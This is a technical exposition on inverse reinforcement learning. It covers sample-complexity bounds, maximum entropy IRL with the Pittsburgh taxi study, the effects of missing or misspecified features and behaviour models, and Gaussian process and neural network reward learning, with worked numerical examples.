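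A second experiment had a known reward. Abbeel and Ng divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions, gave each region one feature, and made about one region in ten rewarding. Moves failed 30% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return was 100. For a tolerance of a tenth of that, the bound is about 100,000 trajectories, but the algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few. A program that repeated the expert's action in states from the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two simple policies that used the same action probabilities throughout a region never reached the expert's level. When Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm the locations of the rewarding regions, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

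The gap between 100,000 demonstrations and a few arises because the bound has to hold in the worst case. Hoeffding's inequality allows for an expert whose total for a feature is 0 in half the demonstrations and the maximum in the other half. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those totals have a standard deviation of 5. If the actual standard deviation is 1, roughly one twenty-fifth as many demonstrations are enough. The two-minute drive also contained many separate encounters with traffic, so it provided more information than a count of one trajectory suggests. Finally, the guarantee covers every possible set of weights, including one that puts all the weight on the feature with the worst estimate.

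*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) shows that bounding a policy's loss using feature averages can be misleading. A program was given one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything, and it ranked three policies by their greatest possible loss. Using the feature-average bound, it ranked a policy that tried to hit other cars above a safe one that preferred the right lane. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in a lane, so the safe policy's preference for the right lane produced the largest mismatch with the demonstration.

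Their alternative samples rewards that are plausible given the expert's actions, calculates how much the policy would lose under each one, and reports a high percentile of the losses. This ranked the three policies correctly. On 9-by-9 grids with eight features, estimates from a single demonstration exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and fell below it in only 2% of trials. Brown and Niekum calculate that the tightest earlier guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations for the same assurance, though their printed formula gives about half that. Their method needs a realistic setting for how reliably the expert acts. When the simulated expert moved randomly a fifth of the time but the program was set for near-perfect choices, the estimate was often too low.

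### Why the number of features can matter little

The factor of $k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound comes from the Euclidean distance, and their own assumptions allow something better. They already assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The difference in return between robot and expert is then no larger than the largest mismatch in any single feature:

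$$|w\cdot(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \;\le\; \big(|w_1| + \dots + |w_k|\big)\,\max_i|\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_{E,i}| \;\le\; \max_i|\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_{E,i}|.$$

Suppose every estimated average is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth, and the program picks the policy whose largest mismatch with the estimates is as small as possible. The expert's own policy has a mismatch of at most $\epsilon/2$, so the chosen policy does at least as well, and its mismatch with the true averages is at most $\epsilon$. Each feature now has to be accurate to within $\epsilon/2$ instead of $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$, and the number of demonstrations becomes

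$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The number of demonstrations needed, $m$, depends on the number of features only through the logarithm. Doubling the number of features at most doubles the chance that one of the estimates is badly off, and because that chance falls exponentially with $m$, a few more demonstrations offset the increase.

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a guarantee of this form. Their theorem replaces $\epsilon$ in the formula with a stricter tolerance of at most $\epsilon/3$, to leave room for other errors, and this multiplies the number of demonstrations by nine. They also believe, after correspondence with Abbeel, that the improvement applies to the projection method. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relies on the same combination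 of bounded weights and Hoeffding's inequality. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the three formulas give:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Smallest largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19,200 | 11,500 | 1,300 |
| 64 | 100,500 | 14,100 | 1,600 |
| 16,384 | 43.9 million | 24,100 | 2,700 |

Increasing the number of features from 15 to 16,384 multiplies the number of parameters by more than a thousand, but it multiplies the demonstrations in the last two columns by about 2.1. So the number of parameters alone does not determine how much data is needed to learn a reward.

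However, the required number of demonstrations grows as slowly as $\log k$ largely because the weights are limited. With one feature per cell, a reward of 1 on a single cell satisfies the limit, and an agent that stays there collects 10. A reward spread evenly over all 16,384 cells also satisfies it, but then each cell is worth about 0.00006 and no policy can collect more than about 0.0006, so every policy meets a guarantee to within 1. If every cell could have a reward of up to 1 regardless of the others, errors in thousands of cells could add up, and the required number of demonstrations would grow far faster than $\log k$. A long list of features requires few extra demonstrations when only a few of them matter much, and those few don't have to be identified in advance. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* obtains a similar result for a program that learns from examples of correct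 answers, where the amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm treats learning as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses weights that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert. In each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the latest policy falls short of the expert, then computes the best policy for the new weights. It returns a mixture that gives every round's policy the same probability. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ for the projection method.

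Syed and Schapire's algorithm does not allow negative weights, so someone has to declare in advance whether each feature is good or bad. This allows the algorithm to beat a poor expert. In a driving simulator, a "bad" expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method reproduced those figures exactly, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. Its results were the same with no expert at all, which suggests that the declared signs of the features produced the good driving and the demonstration added little. If a feature's sign is unknown, the feature can be listed twice, once negated, but the algorithm then imitates the expert as Abbeel and Ng's does.

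### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different policies and mixtures of policies can produce the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever one it reaches. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the expert's feature expectations, because it adds no preference beyond that match.

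Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory, without discounting, and let $\tilde f$ be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. Attach a multiplier $w_i$ to each feature's constraint and a multiplier $\nu$ to the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

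$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. This is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and a linear reward, and the multipliers turn out to be the reward's weights. The derivation holds when actions have certain outcomes. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions.

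Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $L(w) = w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau).$$

This is the expert's average features minus the model's. If the expert has more of a feature than the model predicts, the program raises that feature's weight. At the maximum the two averages are equal, so the performance guarantee for matched features applies too. The second derivative of $L$ is minus the covariance of the features, so $L$ has a single peak and the program can't get stuck on a lower one.

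Suppose the only feature of the cup's three paths is their clearance from the laptop: 1 for the path over it, 2 for the path past its edge and 3 for the wide detour. In ten demonstrations the owner takes the detour eight times and the edge path twice, so the average clearance is $\tilde f = 2.8$.

| Weight | Over the laptop | Past its edge | Wide detour | Average clearance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
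| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.58 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 2.85 | −0.05 |
| 1.72 | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 | 2.80 | 0 |

The fitted weight is 1.72. The model matches the average clearance but not the exact proportions, and it gives the path over the laptop a probability of 2.6% although the owner never took it. If the owner had taken the detour all ten times, the gradient would be positive at every weight, so the weight would grow without limit. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this. The optimisation method that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

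The sum in the gradient covers every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. The program makes two passes to avoid listing them all. The first works backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The second pass works forwards from the start and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features and adding the results gives the model's average feature totals.

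### Twenty-two weights for Pittsburgh's roads

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers, whom they recorded around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, circular or noisy. They used a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

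The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and each segment was a state. The reward had only 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, as well as the number of turns of each kind. The destination changed from trip to trip but the weights did not, so every trip helped to estimate the same 22 weights. Each method then had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

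| Method | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The three learned methods all used linear rewards over the same features. Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the drivers' routes better than all others by a clear margin, which works badly when the drivers' routes are imperfect and no weights make them optimal. The turn-by-turn model applies a Boltzmann rule to each turn separately. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, it gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third.

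The advantage of maximum entropy IRL over the other methods was statistically significant, but most of the 78.79% comes from drivers' preference for fast roads, which the first row captures without any learning. Learning the weights added about 6 percentage points. Nearly half the test trips still departed from the prediction for more than a tenth of their length. Some of that may be noise, and some may reflect preferences that 22 features cannot express, such as avoiding one particular road at rush hour. With a separate weight for each segment, a program would have had to learn more than 300,000 weights from 1,850 trips, including many weights for roads that no training trip used. Ziebart and colleagues did not try this, so their study shows that a short list of features can be enough for a large network, but not how much worse a longer list would have done.

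### Faster rates for linear rewards

The bounds of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire scale with $1/\epsilon^2$, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that for some measures of error, ten times the accuracy takes only about ten times the demonstrations.

Their theorem concerns IRL with a linear reward and the entropy-regularised model, whose bonus for randomness has weight $\lambda$. For $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat w$ satisfy

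$$\|\hat w - w_\star\|_H^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\, n^2}.$$

Here $w_\star$ are the weights that unlimited data would give, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The norm on the left counts errors in the weights more heavily when they change behaviour more. $B$ bounds the feature totals along a trajectory, and $\kappa$ is the smallest effect that any change of weights has on behaviour. The *effective dimension* $d_\star$ measures the noise in the expert's features relative to the information they carry. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the expert fits the model exactly, $d_\star$ equals $\lambda k$.

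The same $1/n$ rate holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learned one, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence shrinks faster than the error in the weights, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because it curves like the bottom of a bowl around its minimum. A small error in the weights therefore raises the divergence by about the square of that error.

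The theorem assumes known, bounded features, a limit on the size of the weights, and a positive $\kappa$, which means that every change of weights must alter the policy. Features that differ only by potential-based shaping violate this last condition, although the proof can be adapted to ignore weight changes that have no effect on the policy. The theorem still applies when no linear reward explains the expert, but the mismatch then falls towards that of the best linear reward instead of towards zero. It also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which becomes large when $\lambda$ is small or when some combination of weights barely affects behaviour.

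Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, when outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model, no method can reduce the squared error in the weights below order $\lambda k/n$. This bound is proportional to the number of features $k$, not its logarithm. It is consistent with Syed and Schapire's result because the two concern different goals. Performing about as well as the expert requires only that no important feature average is far off, while recovering the weights, or the expert's whole pattern of behaviour, requires information about each of the $k$ directions.

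Copying the expert's actions achieves the same fast $k/n$ rate as learning a reward if the policy has a simple form with $k$ parameters. Learning a reward has the statistical advantage when the expert's goals are simple but the resulting behaviour is complicated. For example, a taxi driver's 22 preferences produce a different sequence of turns for every destination.

In November 2026, Villin and colleagues, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extended the fast rate to rewards that have to work in several environments. Their program first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then repeatedly collects another in whichever environment would add the most information about the weights. They prove that the largest loss in any of these environments (including the bonus for randomness) falls roughly as $1/n$, and that after the first phase the rate doesn't depend on the number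 of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further loss remains if the best policy there depends on weights that none of the demonstrations could reveal. These proofs assume a finite number of states, known features, and an expert who is optimal for a linear reward with a known $\lambda$. An expert who departs from this optimal behavior adds a proportional error.

They tested the program on sets of 100 small mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. When the program chose mazes by how informative they were, right from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to become as accurate as it was after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The full method used a third of its demonstrations on the first phase and caught up after about 60, so the first phase, which the proof requires, slowed learning in practice. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked all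 three goals. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

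## What a linear reward gets wrong when features are missing or badly chosen

The guarantees for linear rewards assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. This assumption can fail because a feature has the wrong shape, so that no weight on it expresses what the expert likes, or because the list leaves out something the expert cares about. Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment does not fix either problem.

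### A driver who likes moderate speed

Suppose the only feature is a car's speed $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is $wv$. The best speed is 1 if $w$ is positive and 0 if $w$ is negative, and all speeds are equally good if $w$ is zero. No value of $w$ makes 0.5 better than all other speeds, which is the same problem as in the mini-golf example.

The consequences can be worse than a slightly wrong speed. Suppose the driver's true reward is $4v - 4v^2$, which is 1 at a speed of 0.5 and 0 at either end, but the learner's only feature is speed. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. The driver always travels at 0.5, so the feature expectation is 5. Abbeel and Ng's projection method starts from a policy that keeps the car parked, tries a positive weight, finds that full speed has a feature expectation of 10, and stops at an even mixture of the two policies. The mixture matches the driver's average speed,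 but the car stays parked in half of its runs and travels at full speed in the other half, so its return is 0 and the driver's is 10. Maximum entropy IRL fits a weight of zero to the same data, so its learned reward doesn't depend on speed.

Adding $v^2$ as a second feature solves the problem. The driver's feature expectations are now (5, 2.5). The first round again leads to full speed, with feature expectations of (10, 10), and the mixture closest to the driver's expectations is (3.75, 3.75). Subtracting this from the driver's expectations gives weights of (1.25, −1.25), and the reward $1.25v - 1.25v^2$ peaks at a speed of exactly 0.5. The new reward is curved in speed but still linear in its weights, so the same algorithms and sample bounds apply.

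### Schools and narrow roads

A missing feature is harder to notice, because another feature can stand in for it. For example, two towns might each have 100 roads, of which 18 have a school and 20 are narrow.

| Type of road | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, no school | 80 | 62 |
| Wide, school | 0 | 18 |
| Narrow, school | 18 | 0 |
| Narrow, no school | 2 | 20 |

On each road, a driver goes either fast or slowly. Going slowly always has a reward of 0, while going fast has a reward of 1 on roads without a school and −2 on roads with one. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, drivers go fast on 73% of trips on roads without a school and 12% of trips on roads with one.

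The program has no feature for schools. Its two features record whether the car is going fast and whether it is going fast on a narrow road. In the first town's demonstrations, the car goes fast on 73% of trips along wide roads and 18% of trips along narrow ones, and maximum entropy IRL fits weights of 1 and −2.51. Going fast on a narrow road therefore has a learned reward of −1.51. A robot that optimises this reward goes fast on wide roads and slowly on narrow ones. If it drives each road once, it collects 80 of a possible 82 points, losing two on the narrow roads without a school.

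In the second town the robot still slows down on the 20 narrow roads, where it has no reason to, and speeds past all 18 schools. It collects $62 - 36 = 26$ points out of 82. A robot that went fast everywhere would collect 46, so learning to slow down on narrow roads lowers the robot's score by 20 points.

More demonstrations from the first town would only make the estimate of −2.51 more precise. Fitting the second town's demonstrations separately gives weights of 0.38 and +0.62, which would mean that drivers especially like speeding on narrow roads. When a weight changes sign between towns, either the drivers differ or a feature is missing.

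The missing feature causes this mistake, so even a neural network would make it if it received only speed and road width. No function of those two quantities can distinguish a school road from another road of the same width. Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a finite list of features limits which rewards a program can learn, whatever function combines them.

### How much the error can cost

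Abbeel and Ng briefly consider a reward that is only approximately linear. They write it as $R^*(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + \xi(s)$, where $\xi(s)$ is the part that the features miss, and say that performance degrades gracefully: the robot does worse than the expert by at most $O(e)$, where $e$ is the largest size of $\xi$ in any state. The notation hides a factor that depends on $\gamma$. To find it, write the average return of a policy $\pi$ as

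$$V(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi) + E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\xi(s_t)\Big].$$

The second term lies between $-e/(1-\gamma)$ and $e/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the missing part adds $e$ to the expert's reward at every step and subtracts $e$ from the robot's. If the robot matches the expert's features closely enough to lose at most $\epsilon$ under the linear part, then

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

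The last term is $20e$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $200e$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Syed and Schapire include it in the theorem for their own algorithm.

The driver who likes moderate speed shows that the loss can reach the bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$. A constant reward of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of that driver's true reward, and adding a multiple of speed cannot reduce the largest error, so $e = 0.5$. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, and the mixture of parking and full speed loses exactly 10.

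"Graceful" is still a fair description if the loss is measured against the largest possible return. When rewards cannot exceed 1, that maximum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the missing part of the reward reduces the return by at most a fraction $2e$ of it, for any discount factor. If the error $e$ is 0.05 per step, the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum. That may still be too much if good and bad driving differ by only a few per cent of the return.

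The guarantee also covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the narrow roads in the first town had been exactly the school roads, a weight of −3 on driving fast on narrow roads would have reproduced the true reward everywhere in that town, and $e$ would have been 0. In the second town, driving fast on a wide road is worth 1 in some places and −2 in others, so no weights bring $e$ below 1.5. The proof also depends on matching an expert's features, and a robot that takes its old weights to the second town has none to match there.

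### Errors in the model of the person

A program can also have the right features but assume the wrong model of how a person's reward leads to behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. They counted an error as harmless if a program with unlimited data would still learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

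If the program assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that assumption can make it learn the wrong reward. A step-by-step Boltzmann model tolerates far larger departures. In this model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the best return available after taking it. The learned reward then has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the program can be wrong only about $\beta$, the parameter that sets how strongly the person favors better actions.

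None of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the learned reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. It proves that even the smallest error in the discount factor can make this distance at least 0.5.

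Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose the program uses $\gamma = 0.9$ but the person's discount factor is 0.89. The program cannot detect a shaping term $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in the reward, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the term never affects behaviour. For the person, the term that has no effect would be $0.89\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the difference of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is a real reward for reaching certain states. If the potential in some state is 1,000, the person gets 10 extra points per visit.

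Small errors in the recorded behaviour can distort the inferred reward even more. Two people with very weak, opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a slight error can reverse the reward inferred for either of them.

These theorems describe the worst case, and the reward of a person with strong preferences is much easier to infer. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour from data is difficult too. The same paper reports a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions are always available to a program that favours simple explanations and learns the reward and the model together from one set of data.

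A short list of features may help against errors in the discount factor, because it may be unable to express the huge shaping terms that make those errors harmful. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards for this reason, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. Shortening the list makes that less likely. Their theorems assume the true reward is included. In the school example it isn't, so even the reassuring result about the Boltzmann model doesn't apply.

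### Detecting a missing feature through $\beta$

A program can sometimes detect that none of its candidate rewards explains what a person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by estimating $\beta$ together with the weights, whereas most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. If some set of weights explains the demonstrations well, the person looks like a good optimiser and the estimate of $\beta$ is high. If none does, the person seems to act at random and the estimate is low for every set of weights. The weights need a fixed length for this to work, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

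The three paths for the coffee cup illustrate the calculation, again with the laptop reward and the short-path reward as candidates. Suppose the owner always takes the middle path, past the laptop's edge. Both rewards give this path the same probability, which falls as $\beta$ rises. If $\beta$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 5 and all combinations of reward and $\beta$ are equally probable at the start, the probability that $\beta = 0$ rises to 47% after one demonstration, 69% after three and 96% after ten, while the two rewards remain equally probable. If the owner had instead taken the wide detour three times, the probability of the laptop reward would be 98%, mostly with $\beta$ at 2 or 5.

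In the experiment, 12 people moved a robot arm with seven joints by hand to carry a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The program could use three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones.

When the participants' task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high $\beta$ for the correct weights. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the program had no feature, $\beta$ was low for all the weights. The participants then repeated this second task from a different position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop as well. From one such path, the program inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.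 This is the school problem again, and it could not be detected from $\beta$. Other participants did not avoid the laptop, and confidence was lower when the program combined all 12 demonstrations.

The program also came close to a false alarm when participants had to keep the cup near the table. Its feature for this goal favoured moving the cup down to table height at once, but participants lowered it gradually. Individual demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts at the goal, and the program identified it clearly only from all 12 together.

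Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. They estimated $\beta$ from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{d}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $d$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ sets how much the person dislikes effort. A push straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup a little is inefficient and probably had another purpose, so the robot changes its weights less in response.

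Another 12 people tested this method against one with a fixed $\beta$. When they corrected a feature the robot didn't have, such as a cup's tilt when it only knew about the cup's height, estimating $\beta$ kept the robot significantly closer to the desired motion. When they corrected a known feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't think the robot understood the task better. That makes sense, since a low $\beta$ is a reason to ignore a push or ask for help, but someone still has to supply or teach the missing feature.

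Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person, because both make behaviour look random. The method is also less sensitive with a larger family of rewards, since some reward will then fit almost any single demonstration. Varied demonstrations help, because a wrong reward is less likely to explain all of them.

### The case for linear rewards

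A linear reward can represent a curved preference if its features are nonlinear, as $v^2$ was for the driver who likes moderate speed. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) summarises Ng and Russell's founding paper as arguing that linear rewards are generally sufficient for this reason, and that they keep the computation feasible. However, the designer has to know which curves and combinations matter. One who doesn't could divide each quantity into ten ranges and give every combination its own feature, but five quantities would then need 100,000 features.

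The defence against the worry about missing features is that people can list what matters even when they can't say how much it matters, a view Syed and Schapire attribute to Abbeel and Ng. Bobu and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a complete list is impossible for most real tasks. Shi and Knox offer a procedure for making better lists.

It starts with a plain description of the task and asks why each objective matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to minimising time, while "drive smoothly" leads to minimising passenger discomfort. The designer then finds a measure for each underlying objective, such as trip time in seconds or peak acceleration. If someone mentions slowing down near schools, asking why should lead to the danger to children, which is as relevant on a wide road as on a narrow one, but this objective will be missed if nobody mentions schools or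 safety.

The designer then shortens the list by drawing a graph of which quantities cause which and giving each quantity a weight, such as the effort of measuring it. A quantity counts as covered if it is on the final list or if all its direct causes are covered. Finding the list with the lowest total weight that covers everything important is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. It is like finding the set of pipes that takes the least effort to block so that no water gets from the sources to the taps.

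This step can bring back the problem of shape. Suppose speed is the only listed cause of both trip time and crashes, and is the easiest of the three to measure. The algorithm then keeps speed and drops the other two. The reward is now linear in speed, so the best speed is again 0 or 1. Keeping time and crashes as separate features would have allowed a compromise. The designer can prevent this by giving speed a high penalty for being a poor substitute, but must anticipate the problem.

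Finally, the procedure fits the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it, and the next question divides the remaining weights roughly in half. When the only trade-off is between time and money, and an hour is worth between \$0 and \$64 to a passenger, six questions narrow its value to a range of \$1. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only logarithmically with the precision required.

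Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because every question concerns weights that all the earlier answers allow. A mistaken answer therefore rules out the true weights for good, and no later contradiction reveals the mistake. If a person answers each question wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 questions is 64%. Shi and Knox prove that their selection step finds the minimum-cost list and that the number of questions stays within their bound, but they report no experiments or user trials. It is therefore still unknown whether people who follow the procedure leave out fewer features than people who simply write a list.

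## Neural network and Gaussian process rewards learned from demonstrations

A flexible reward can peak at a moderate speed, or penalise speed only near a police car, without anyone supplying a feature for either pattern. The program must instead learn these patterns from the demonstrations. How many demonstrations it needs depends on what the method assumes about the parts of the reward they give no evidence about.

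### Gaussian process IRL

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of inputs, it gives the function's values a joint normal distribution, usually with a mean of zero. A *kernel* sets how closely the values at two inputs go together. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, applied this to IRL in 2011 with the kernel

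$$k(x, x') = c\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \Lambda_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the feature lists of two states, $c$ is the variance of the reward in any one state, and $\Lambda_i$ sets how much feature $i$ matters. States that agree on every relevant feature get similar rewards, and a feature with $\Lambda_i = 0$ has no effect. The program learns $c$ and the $\Lambda_i$ from the demonstrations, so it can learn which features to ignore.

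Ordinary Gaussian process regression starts from measured values of the function, but nobody can measure the expert's rewards. The program therefore picks a set $X$ of *inducing points*, which are feature lists where it treats the rewards $u$ as unknowns. It gets the reward everywhere else by interpolation:

$$r(x) = k(x, X)\,K^{-1}u,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the inducing points. Suppose the only feature is speed, with $c = 1$ and $\Lambda = 4$, and the rewards at speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0. The interpolated reward at 0.25 is 0.675. The driver who likes moderate speed has a true reward of 0.75 there, so the shape is about right although nobody supplied $v^2$ as a feature. At a speed of 3, far from all three points, the formula gives almost exactly 0, the mean that the Gaussian process started with.

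To choose $u$ and the kernel's settings, the program maximises

$$\log P(D\mid r) \;-\; \tfrac12\,u^\top K^{-1}u \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K| \;+\; \text{a prior on the kernel's settings}.$$

$P(D\mid r)$ is the probability of the demonstrations under a step-by-step Boltzmann model, and the remaining terms favour simple rewards. In the speed example, $u^\top K^{-1}u$ is 2.84 for the peaked reward and 0 for a reward of zero everywhere. With the kernel fixed, the program selects the peaked reward only if it makes the demonstrations about $e^{2.84/2} \approx 4$ times as probable.

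The method becomes slower as demonstrations accumulate. Levine and colleagues used every state in the demonstrations, plus some random states, as inducing points, and the program has to invert $K$ at each step of the optimisation. The inversion time grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, so twice as many points take eight times as long. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but placing them requires knowing where the regions are.

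The main test was *Objectworld*, a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects at random positions. A state's reward is positive if it lies within three squares of colour 1 and two squares of colour 2, negative if it is near colour 1 only, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of closeness to each colour can express this, because colour 2 determines whether being near colour 1 is good or bad. Each demonstration was a path of eight steps, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Sixteen demonstrations, or 128 steps in a grid of 1,024 states, were enough for Levine and colleagues to consistently learn rewards that performed as well as the true one, and the learned rewards also worked in new grids. With 32 demonstrations, adding up to ten irrelevant colours did little harm.

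In a highway simulator, the driver went as fast as possible but, near police vehicles, slowed to at most double the speed of traffic. On the training roads, linear maximum entropy IRL did only modestly worse than the Gaussian process when both used discrete features. On new roads the linear method did much worse, because it had fitted the driving with the wrong features. The Gaussian process did about as well with 2 to 16 demonstrations from people driving the simulated car as with computer-generated ones.

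These results show that flexible rewards do not always need a lot of data. But Levine and colleagues supplied features such as the distance to each colour, and chose tasks that linear rewards could not express. They expected linear methods to do about as well when someone already knows the right features.

### Deep maximum entropy IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose size does not have to grow with the number of demonstrations. The network $r_\theta$ takes in a state's features and outputs its reward. The change to maximum entropy IRL is small. The gradient for a linear reward is the expert's average features minus the model's, which is the same as the difference in visits to each state, multiplied by that state's features and summed. For a network, the derivative of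 its output replaces the features:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - E[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

$\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrations visit state $s$, and $E[\mu(s)]$ is how often the current model would.

In the coffee cup example, a weight of 1 on clearance gave the three paths probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, while the owner took them with frequencies of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the probabilities from the frequencies gives −0.090, −0.045 and +0.135. For a linear reward, multiplying these differences by the clearances of 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives the gradient of about 0.22 in the earlier table. For a network, the same differences are multiplied by the derivatives of its output for each path with respect to its weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, calculates those derivatives.

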